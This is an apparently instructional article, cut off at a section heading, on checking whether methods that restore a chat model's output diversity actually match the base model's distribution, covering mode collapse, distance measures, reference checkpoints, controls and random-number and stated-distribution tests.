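# How to check whether a chat model's recovered outputs have the base model's real diversity

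## What is being recovered, and how it can be faked

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers usually make one in two phases. Pre-training trains the model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and produces a *base model*. Post-training tunes the base model on demonstrations, human preferences or automatically scored tasks until it behaves like an assistant, and produces a *chat model*. Chat models follow instructions and mostly give better answers, but their answers vary far less. Several methods are meant to recover the base model's outputs from a chat model. Checking whether they work takes care, because text can be varied, odd and quite unlike a chatbot's without following the base model's probabilities.

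### The base model as a distribution

For a prompt $x$, a base model gives every possible continuation $y$, made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

To produce text, a sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can differ from the first token and end up as different stories. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes one story sampled from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In it, Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm one. The same base model also gave some probability to a glowing reference, and to David confessing. A recovery method has to restore the whole set of probabilities, and no single story can show whether it has.

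Suppose the prompt is "She opened the letter and", and only five continuations are possible. The base model gives "laughed" a probability of 0.40, "wept" 0.30, "frowned" 0.15, "fainted" 0.10 and "sang" 0.05.

*Temperature* is a setting, $T$, that changes the probabilities in such a list. The sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ "laughed" rises to 0.56 and "sang" falls below 0.01, while at $T = 2$ "laughed" falls to 0.30 and "sang" rises to 0.11. Temperature changes how steeply the probabilities fall from the most likely word to the least likely, but the five words stay in the same order.

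### What post-training does to it

Some narrowing is deliberate. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the evidence makes it 80% likely, a good assistant answers "probably" every time. A text predictor might instead answer "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest.

But the narrowing also reaches questions where many answers are equally good, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a mechanism for that. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters still leaned towards whichever response a base model considered more likely. So the reward that post-training maximises contains, besides real quality, a bonus of $\alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B served as the base model. The usual training objective also charges a penalty, with weight $\beta$,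 for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the best solution to that trade-off is

$$p_{\text{chat}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

which is the base distribution at temperature $1/\gamma$. Take $\alpha = 0.57$ and, for illustration, $\beta = 0.05$. Then $\gamma$ is 12.4, and the toy model now gives "laughed" 0.97 and "wept" 0.03. The other three together come up less than once in 100,000 draws. This concentration on a few favoured answers is *mode collapse*.

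*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which brought the term from image generators into discussions of language models, gives reasons to doubt that sharpening fully explains the lost diversity. If it did, setting the temperature to 12.4 would be enough to bring back the original five numbers exactly. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often gave a single next token more than 99% probability. The base model, davinci, gave widely varied replies. Janus then edited the tuned model's reply midway and let it continue, and in several cases the text returned to its usual ending, once word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little,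 and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it had moved far from the usual reply.

The toy case has only five continuations, while a real model has tens of thousands of tokens at every step, most of them nonsense in context. A temperature high enough to restore the sensible alternatives also makes the nonsense more likely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found cases in GPT-4o where the top option was over a million times more likely than the runner-up. Getting back to a 70/30 split in those cases would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

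Janus's report first attributed the collapse in text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model based on raters' preferences. Janus later learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model, and corrected the post. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports more collapse in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in models trained with RLHF. It also reports that some of the RLHF models were more varied than base models.

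Later work also suggests that the loss of diversity has no single cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the meaning of outputs varied on 15 tasks after each stage of post-training in the open model family Olmo 3. In the line of models tuned on reasoning traces from two teacher models, the first stage, which trains the model to imitate example answers, removed 62% of the base model's diversity. In a second line, which used broader data, the same kind of stage removed 38%, and preference tuning then removed another 23 percentage points. Both lines finished with a little over a third of the base model's diversity. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The loss seems to depend heavily on the training data, so someone checking a chat model can't assume that it lost diversity in the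 same way as another. The loss itself is well documented, most recently in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), where the tuned model chose numbers less evenly than its base model in all 15 usable pairs.

### Why anyone wants the spread back

A predictor is useful because users can condition it, which means supplying some text and seeing what tends to follow. Marks and colleagues explain that even a base model can serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of an assistant being helpful. Often the interesting conditions are improbable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers using predictors to plan ways to reduce AI risks, points out that more demanding requests require conditioning on something less likely.

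The answer then depends on the small probabilities. In the toy case, suppose the user learns that she neither laughed nor wept. The base model now gives "frowned" a probability of 0.50, "fainted" 0.33 and "sang" 0.17, while the sharpened model gives "frowned" more than 0.99. Ordinary sampling did not reveal the sharpened model's errors on these three rare continuations, but those errors determine the answer once the common continuations are ruled out.

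Diversity also matters in more everyday uses. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see their move probabilities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model lost by a net 15 points per hundred rounds, and its chat version lost by 50. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents treat each call as one person's answer, so they need the answers to differ in the right proportions. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds another use, drawing many attempts at a problem to find a correct solution, which helps little when the attempts are all alike.

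### The routes back

Prompting methods change the request without changing the chat model. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses and their probabilities. They report that it recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing.

Sampling rules change how the next token is chosen. Temperature is the simplest. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combines a base model with its chat version during generation, which requires access to the base model.

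One way to recover base behaviour is to change the chat model's weights. When Jang and colleagues scaled the difference between the tuned and base weights to zero, they necessarily got the base behaviour back, because this restores the base model. Recovery is harder when the base model was never released. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that the researcher Jack Morris released a modified gpt-oss-20b and claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", though not its weights.

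Whether prompting can work is in dispute. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time cannot repair the collapse without further training. But they tested only switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which produced no recovery. That leaves open whether other prompts or sampling rules could work. The 66.8% figure cited as evidence that prompting does work is a diversity score, which is the wrong kind of measure to support that claim.

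### Spread and match

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one outcome is certain, and its maximum for five outcomes is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, when all are equally likely. Swapping probabilities between outcomes doesn't change the entropy.

*Total variation distance* compares two distributions outcome by outcome:

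$$TV(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap, and it equals the amount of probability you would have to move to turn $p$ into $q$.

Here is the toy base model beside three candidates for its recovered outputs. The probabilities are in the order laughed, wept, frowned, fainted, sang.

| Candidate | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Distance from base |
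|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Uniform | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| Collapsed | 0.97, 0.03, 0, 0, 0 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

The reversed candidate has the same five probabilities as the base model in a different order, so its entropy is identical and a report could truthfully claim that it has 100% of the base model's diversity. But its distance from the base model is half of 0.35 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.35, or 0.55, which is almost as large as the collapsed model's. The uniform candidate scores 116% on diversity and is still 0.30 away from the base model.

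So a diversity score alone cannot show that two distributions match. Different entropies rule out a match, since identical distributions have the same entropy, but equal entropies are weak evidence of one, partly because anyone can adjust the temperature of the wrong distribution until its entropy is 1.39. A higher score is also not always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) documents models that were more diverse than their target distribution, so a better fit meant less variety.

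Zhang and colleagues report one comparison of the more useful kind, in which they had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities. The resulting distribution was close to the frequencies of state names in a public collection of pre-training text. However, that collection is a proxy for Claude's base model, which may produce a different distribution.

### Four things a varied output may be

Suppose a method makes a chat model's outputs visibly more varied. We hope this is because they follow the base model's distribution. Over many runs, "laughed" would then appear about 40% of the time and "sang" about 5%, as in the base model, and the distributions would also match on other prompts.

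The recovered output may also be a chat model's imitation of a base model. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, in a model that has learned to simulate many, and that character can itself play a role. A prompt that asks for raw, unfiltered web text may therefore produce the Assistant's idea of such text. A LessWrong commenter raised this suspicion in 2025 about a trick for making Claude Opus 4 write like a base model. The reversed row shows one form this could take. The imitation writes "Sang" in 40% of runs because that word seems like something a chatbot would never write.

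A chat model that no longer sounds like the Assistant has not necessarily recovered the base model's behavior. In the experiments behind Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, researchers pushed the internal activity of chat models away from the Assistant, and at high settings some models adopted a theatrical, mystical style whatever the prompt. A base model's style follows its prompt, so a single style for every prompt looks like another collapse in diversity.

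Added noise can also look like recovery. High temperatures, random words in the prompt and shuffled answer options all make outputs differ from run to run, and they tend to move the distribution towards the uniform row. The chat model's most likely answers lose probability and the others gain it, regardless of how likely they were under the base model. Noise can even reduce the measured distance from the base, since the uniform row is closer to it (0.30) than the collapsed row is (0.57). An improvement over the untreated chat model is therefore weak evidence of recovery.

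Finally, the variety may come from a newly learned distribution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that rewards diversity as well as quality and ties different kinds of response to special tokens in the prompt. *Sample What You Say* (2026) aims to make models sample from the distributions they state. Either method may meet a user's needs, but its target distribution comes from the new training, so any agreement with the base model has to be shown separately.

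Ordinary chat models may also be acquiring this sort of variety. The essay *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026) describes older chat models as strikingly "mode-collapsed" compared with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025, according to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, so there is little reason to think the newer models are closer to their base models, and they may just have learned more ways to write.

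## Choosing the reference and the controls

Outputs that follow the base model's distribution can look much like outputs that imitate it, contain added noise or follow a newly learned distribution. To tell them apart, a tester needs a reference to compare the recovered outputs with, and controls that show what the comparison looks like when recovery has failed. It is best to choose both before running any test, because afterwards it is easy to find a reference that makes the recovery look successful.

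### Three possible references

The best reference is the exact checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from which post-training started. The tester can sample from it on any prompt and read its probabilities directly, then measure how far the recovered outputs are from the base model's on those prompts. The OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI suit this work well because, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the release includes the weights, the full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the developers finished pre-training with several runs on the same data in different orders and then averaged the resulting weights. The right reference is that average, not the weights from any single run.

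If the developer never released the base model, a related one can stand in, such as a smaller model from the same family, but the conclusion is much looser. Suppose the recovered outputs are 0.15 from the related model in total variation distance, and the related model is 0.12 from the true base. The recovered outputs could then be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.27 from the true base, because total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality. Outsiders can't measure the 0.12 either, and can only estimate it roughly by checking how far apart two public base models are on the same prompts. So a related model can show that the outputs resemble a base model's more than a chat model's, but it can't show that a method has recovered one particular base model. This limit applies to Morris's modified gpt-oss-20b, because the original base model isn't public.

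Human text alone is the weakest reference. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, took texts from a corpus of contemporary British English, gave each model the first 500 words, and compared its continuation with what the author had written next. They scored six dimensions of style, such as how narrative a text is. Human style also shifts between the first and second parts of a text, so they divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the human shift. The Llama 3.1 base model shifted about as much as the human authors.

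However, a corpus has only one human continuation for each prompt, so it can show whether outputs look right on average across many prompts, but not whether "laughed" should come up in 40% of runs. Base models also predict human text imperfectly. The base model davinci-002 did well in this benchmark, but its style still shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. A method that recovered davinci-002 perfectly would reproduce those shifts, and a tester with only human text would count them as errors.

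### What counts as the base model

Even the right checkpoint may not be a pure predictor of web text. Some developers end pre-training with *midtraining*, a shorter stage on data chosen to build particular skills. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this stage used about 100 billion tokens, of which 6% were instruction data (requests paired with good responses) and 8% were synthetic reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length. Olmo 3's developers included both partly to prepare the model for post-training. They also tried adding the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat, but the resulting models kept producing those tokens, and the score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49% to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The developers then removed the tokens and kept the conversations as plain text. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore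 learned from chatbot-style exchanges, even though its outputs lack the chat tokens that would make this obvious.

Midtraining data affects a base model's behaviour. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, noticed that most reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data open with "Okay", and that the base model tends to reason at length when its response begins with that word. When they replaced "Okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model, starting a response with "Chicken" had the same effect.

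Chatbot text also gets into pre-training data by accident, because people post it on the web. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to the fallout-free steel made before the first nuclear tests. They say nobody can rule out that later base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the outputs of other language models.

Base models sometimes refuse requests much as chat models do. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Many of the refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read like a chatbot's, perhaps because both models came out after ChatGPT and could have learned from its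 replies.

LLaMA 1 is the useful contrast because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing almost stopped the Qwen and Gemma base models from refusing, but it did not have that effect on LLaMA 1. Since LLaMA 1 refused despite its older data, leaked chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. A base model trained on text about assistants may predict that an assistant would turn down a harmful request.

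These rates depend heavily on the prompt. One of the researchers later tested Pythia 12B, a base model with public training data. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt also included a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant. The 48% is the share of requests for which the single most likely response was a refusal, so repeated sampling could give a different figure.

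Some developers now put refusals into pre-training on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues meant to teach models to decline harmful requests before any post-training. But matching refusals in the base and tuned models may have different causes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training changes the internal pattern behind refusing, so the base model's pattern has only a limited effect in the tuned model.

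A refusal among the recovered outputs doesn't prove that the method failed, because the base model may refuse too. The refusal rate should be compared with the base model's rate on the same prompts. If the base model refuses in half of its runs, a method that recovers no refusals has missed the distribution about as badly as one that recovers only refusals. A report should also name the checkpoint it used, because matching the Olmo 3 base model is different from producing text like the raw internet's.

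### Matching the conditions

A difference in sampling settings can easily be mistaken for a difference between models. For example, *top-p* sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.9, the toy base model keeps "laughed", "wept", "frowned" and "fainted", whose probabilities add up to 0.95, and never produces "sang".

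Suppose that a method recovers the base distribution perfectly. The tester samples the recovered model without truncation but leaves top-p at 0.9 for the base model. On this one word the two sides differ by 0.05, and the error grows with length. If top-p removes 5% of the probability at every step, the distance between the two distributions over texts of $n$ tokens is

$$TV = 1 - 0.95^n$$

because $0.95^n$ is the chance that a text from the full distribution contains none of the removed tokens. The distance is 0.64 for 20 tokens and 0.99 for 100, so a perfect recovery would look like an almost total failure.

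The base model should run at temperature 1 with no truncation, since those settings leave its probabilities unchanged. Using another setting for both models treats them equally but changes the distribution to be recovered. Karouzos and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. In the toy case, those settings raise the probability of "laughed" from 0.40 to 0.52 and remove "sang", so a method that matched such samples would have recovered a narrower distribution than the base model's. If a method works by changing the temperature or the truncation, that change is part of the method being tested and applies only to the chat model.

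Prompt format is harder to match. Base models continue raw text, while chat models normally receive their input in a *chat template*, which wraps each message in markers showing who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that the template itself narrows the outputs in both meaning and topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), researchers asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. The models mostly described time as a river or a weaver when the template was used, but also as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow when it wasn't.

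Jang and colleagues measured the effect of one such mismatch. They asked models to answer according to a stated distribution and measured how far the answers were from it. The Qwen2.5 base model, prompted with three worked examples, was off by 0.20. Its chat version was off by 0.54 with the chat template and no examples, but by 0.46 with the base model's prompt. So nearly a quarter of the apparent gap between the two models came from the prompt. For a tuned version of OLMo 2, the same switch made almost no difference, so testers have to measure the effect for each model. They can do this when the weights are public, but when the chat model is available only through an interface that imposes the template, the result reflects the model and template together.

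Worked examples in the prompt $x$, known as *few-shot* examples, are another problem because they change the distribution $p(y \mid x)$ that the method is supposed to recover. If a prompt's three examples are all sad stories, "wept" becomes more likely. Jang and colleagues used few-shot examples because base models don't reliably follow bare instructions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) avoids them for a similar reason, and instead starts every story with the first 20 tokens of one written by a human. This also helps the base models, which otherwise often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story. For most checks, the simplest prompt is ordinary text that breaks off midway, since a base model needs no examples to continue it.

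The tester should copy prompts exactly, down to the spaces and line breaks. Wang and colleagues found that the punctuation and spacing around a base model's first word could change whether the model went on to refuse.

Output length also affects measured diversity, because longer texts have more room to differ and a chat model may stop after one sentence where a base model continues for pages. The usual remedy is to cut all outputs to the same length. Cutting by characters is safer than cutting by tokens if the two models divide text into tokens differently, as is likely with a related base model, because 100 tokens from one may be a longer text than 100 from the other. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, solve the same problem for probability-based scores by dividing by the number of bytes in the text.

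### Four controls

A distance of 0.30 from the base model is hard to interpret on its own. Four controls, run on the same prompts with the same number of samples, provide points of comparison.

The first control compares the base model with itself. Two sets of samples from one model differ by chance. For the toy model, with 200 draws in each set, the distance between them averages about 0.07, so even a perfect recovery would score about that rather than zero. This control also catches mistakes in the test. If two sets of base samples are 0.30 apart, a setting probably changed between the runs.

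The distance between the untouched chat model and the base model shows how much there is to recover. In the toy case, this distance is 0.57. If the two models are already close on a prompt, success there is not evidence that the method works, so the tester should choose prompts where they clearly differ.

Next, the tester asks the chat model to act like a base model, to check whether a method is only producing imitation. If one plain sentence asking for raw text gets as close to the base model as a method's elaborate prompt, the elaborate prompt has added nothing. Milička and colleagues needed a request of this kind to run their benchmark, because chat models tended to treat the opening of a text as a problem to solve until a system prompt asked them to continue it in the same style. The tester should try several wordings and keep the one that brings the outputs closest to the base model's,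 since a weak control makes any method look effective.

The last control is the chat model at high temperature, which shows how much of the improvement comes from added randomness. Raising the toy chat model's temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "laughed" from 0.97 to 0.85 and reduces the model's distance from the base from 0.57 to 0.45, without any recovery method. A tester should try a range of temperatures and compare the recovery method with the best one.

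A method that scored 0.30 would beat the chat model both untouched and at temperature 2. But 0.30 is far above the 0.07 that two sets of base samples give, and the uniform distribution also scores 0.30.

### Checkpoints as a scale

The measure needs testing before use. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and these checkpoints can serve as a scale for the test. If a measure can't separate the base model from the final chat model, it can't detect a partial recovery.

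Khoriaty and colleagues tested a new diversity measure on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model and on its checkpoints after training on example answers, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. To compute the score, a base model processes ten responses to the same prompt in sequence. The score is high if the last response is still hard to predict after the other nine and each response is plausible by itself. The score fell at every stage of training.

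That result supports the measure, but the measure can still score incoherent text higher than coherent text. In a separate test on artificial text, with Qwen2.5-3B as the reader, varied but incoherent responses scored 0.29 and varied coherent ones scored 0.19. Real checkpoints are a poor test for this weakness because post-trained models rarely write scrambled text, so it makes sense to add some deliberately scrambled samples to the scale.

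Some common diversity measures fail even when used to compare the base and chat checkpoints directly. On story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that a score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone using only the first score would conclude that the chat model had no lost diversity to recover.

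Diversity doesn't always fall from one intermediate checkpoint to the next. Jang and colleagues' error score rose at every stage of OLMo 2, but in the reasoning line of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning restored about 4% of the base model's diversity. A measure that shows a small rise in diversity late in post-training may therefore be correct.

A tester who has no intermediate checkpoints can mix samples to get intermediate distances. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the texts comes from the chat model and the rest from the base, the mixture's true total variation distance from the base is $\lambda$ times the chat model's. In the toy case, this distance is 0.14 for $\lambda = 1/4$ and 0.29 for $\lambda = 1/2$, and a sound estimate should match those values within sampling noise.

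Neither kind of scale shows the direction of a difference, so the reversed and collapsed distributions from the toy example would fall very close together on either one.

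## Quick tests with random numbers and stated distributions

The quickest checks use prompts with one-word answers. A random integer, a coin flip or a surname takes only a few tokens, and a tester can compare models by counting their answers. These tests can expose a poor recovery method within minutes, but passing them proves less, because a model that matches its base on coin flips may still write nearly the same story every time.

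### Running the tests

Each prompt breaks off just before the answer.

| Test | Example prompt | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Random integer | Asked for a number from 1 to 100, she said | Most common answer, number of different answers, multiples of 10 |
| Coin flip | He flipped the coin and it landed on | Share of heads |
| Surname | The new chemistry teacher was called Mrs | Shares of the commonest names |
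| Stated distribution | The machine prints A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. This time it printed | Share of A |

The tester runs each prompt about 200 times on the base model, the unmodified chat model and the recovered model. Each run needs a fresh conversation so that no output can affect another. Tools should be off, because a chat model that can run code may call a random number generator.

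With 200 calls, a share near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the collapses described below. But 200 draws over 100 integers average only two per integer, so even two sets from the same model will differ a good deal. That difference is the noise floor. Comparing a few totals, such as how many different integers appear, is safer. A perfectly even sampler would produce about 87 of the 100.

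The tester should also record how often a model gives no usable answer. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the Mistral 7B base model seemed to choose more evenly from 1 to 30 than any other model, but only 2.7% of its probability was on answers consisting of a single valid integer. The paper left out this result because it described so little of the model's behaviour.

### Random integers

West and Potts asked the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They did the same with four post-trained versions of each model. One was Meta's own chat version, and the other three were made with Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a mild lean towards 7. The tuned versions favoured 7 much more heavily, and Meta's chat versions answered 7 most of the time. They measured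 unevenness with chi-squared, a statistic based on the squared gaps between observed and expected counts. The tuned models' scores were roughly ten times as high as the base models', or more.

They also tested whether low entropy alone explained the result. They raised the temperature of each 8-billion-parameter tuned model until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The answers were still spread less evenly than the base model's, because much of the extra randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

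Jang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4o, with 200 calls per prompt at temperature 1. The model answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% when asked for a coin flip. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model never gave it, but it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Banning the most common answer can therefore make the outputs look different without removing the collapse.

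They repeated the test from 1 to 100 on five other chat models, most of them newer:

| Model | Favourite answer | Share of calls | Different integers in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly the most varied, though still short of the 87 that an even sampler would reach. We can't tell from this whether its answers follow its base model's probabilities, because Jang and colleagues had no base models to compare these systems with.

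The problem also appears in later models. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 repeatedly gave the same number when asked for a random four-digit PIN. In its coin-flip test, several models gave heads and tails about equally often in one language but collapsed toward one side in another. A tester should therefore use the same language for the base, chat and recovered models.

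### The base model's own bias is the target

These studies mostly measure distance from an even distribution. A recovery test needs a different target, because base models don't choose evenly either.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* calculates the biases exactly instead of estimating them from samples. For each integer $n$, it adds up the probabilities of the usual ways of writing it, with and without a leading space:

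$$P(n) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x)\, p(\text{stop} \mid x, v)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $v$ is a way of writing $n$. The second factor is the probability that the answer ends there. Without it, the probability of answering "1" would include the probability of answering "17", which begins with the same digit. A tester who has the model's weights can use this method to avoid sampling error.

Base models varied a lot in how evenly they chose numbers. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the OLMo 2 7B base model was only 0.063 from an even distribution in total variation distance. The Qwen3 8B base model was 0.475 away and gave 17 a probability of 0.20. Its chat version gave 17 a probability of 0.96, so it was at least 0.76 from the base. If a recovery method made Qwen3 8B choose perfectly evenly, a tester who used evenness as the target would call it a perfect success. The result would be closer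 to the base than the chat version was, but still 0.475 away.

Multiples of 10 quickly distinguish base answers from chat answers. For numbers from 1 to 100, the typical base model in the study gave 10, 20 and so on up to 90 about as much probability as uniform sampling would, which comes to about 17 round answers in 200 calls. The typical tuned model gave almost none. Base models also gave the endpoints, 1 and 100, less than half as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. A method that produces plenty of variety but no round numbers has probably just spread out the chat model's answers.

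The most likely answer can also differ between the base and chat models. The Qwen3 1.7B base model's most likely number was 17, with a probability of 0.18. The chat version gave 15 a probability of 0.99 and 17 almost none. Simple sharpening would have kept 17 the most likely, so raising the temperature is unlikely to restore the base model's distribution. Some of the change may come from the prompts, since the base model's prompt included two worked examples and the chat model's used a chat template.

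### Surnames and other open answers

Nobody expects all surnames to be equally common, so a tester who uses them is unlikely to assume that an even split is the right answer, which is an easy mistake with coins and integers. The tester has to find out how often the base model writes "Smith" after this particular sentence.

Jang and colleagues ran similar tests in which chat models answered open survey questions, including ones about their occupation and home city. Over 200 calls at temperature 1, the cities named by Llama 3.1 8B's chat version had an entropy of 3.35 nats, about as spread out as 28 equally common cities, while those named by Qwen3 8B's had 0.38 nats, equivalent to fewer than two. So a prompt that is a useful test for one chat model may be less useful for another whose answers are already varied, because there is little diversity to restore.

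Jang and colleagues removed differences in capitals, punctuation and articles before counting open answers. A tester should do the same here so that "Smith" and "Smith." count as the same name.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

In the fourth test, the prompt states the probability of each answer, and the model gives one answer per call. Over many calls, the answers should match the stated proportions. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. So the model used the instruction to pick the likelier option rather than sampling in proportion. The wording also made the model more certain of A, widening the gap between the log probabilities of the top two answers from 6.5 to 14.75 nats.

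Another target distribution gave 1 and 5 a probability of one half each, and 2, 3 and 4 a probability of zero. GPT-4o never answered 2, 3 or 4, but it gave the same number every time instead of splitting its answers between 1 and 5. A five-way target had the same probabilities as the toy base model: 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. GPT-4o gave the most likely option every time, which is a distance of 0.60 from the target.

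The base and chat models compared were smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each was tested on five stated target distributions, including an equal chance of each number from 1 to 5, a fair coin and a 70/30 split. The table shows the average distance between the outputs and the targets.

| Model family | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
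| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did better, but every one of them still failed both of the uneven five-way targets. Jang and colleagues counted a distance above 0.20 as a failure.

On the 70/30 split, the Llama base model was 0.15 from the target and its chat version only 0.02. A perfect recovery would reproduce the base model's error of 0.15, so it would score worse against the stated percentages than the chat model does. The tester should therefore compare the recovered answers with the base model's answers to the same prompt, and use the stated percentages only as a rough guide.

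Jang and colleagues also measured the error at each stage of OLMo 2 7B's post-training. The average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference tuning, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. More training doesn't always increase the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pre-training, scored 0.168, slightly better than the 0.203 of the base model it started from.

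Since different prompts can account for part of the gap between base and chat models, Jang and colleagues also ran a test that kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights, multiplied it by a number $\alpha$ and added the result to the base:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

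Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model. Setting $\alpha = 1.25$ changes the base model further than the developers' tuning did. The tuned model is the version trained on example answers for OLMo 2 and the chat version for Qwen2.5.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
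| Qwen2.5 | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This is good evidence that the tuning itself causes much of the error. But the average score can be insensitive to tuning. Applying half of OLMo 2's update moved the score only from 0.236 to 0.254, so a recovery method could leave half of the change in place and still look nearly perfect. Half the update is much easier to detect in Qwen2.5. Testers who have both the base and tuned weights can make these intermediate models for their own pair to find out how much of the tuning the test can miss.

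### Why a list is not a set of independent calls

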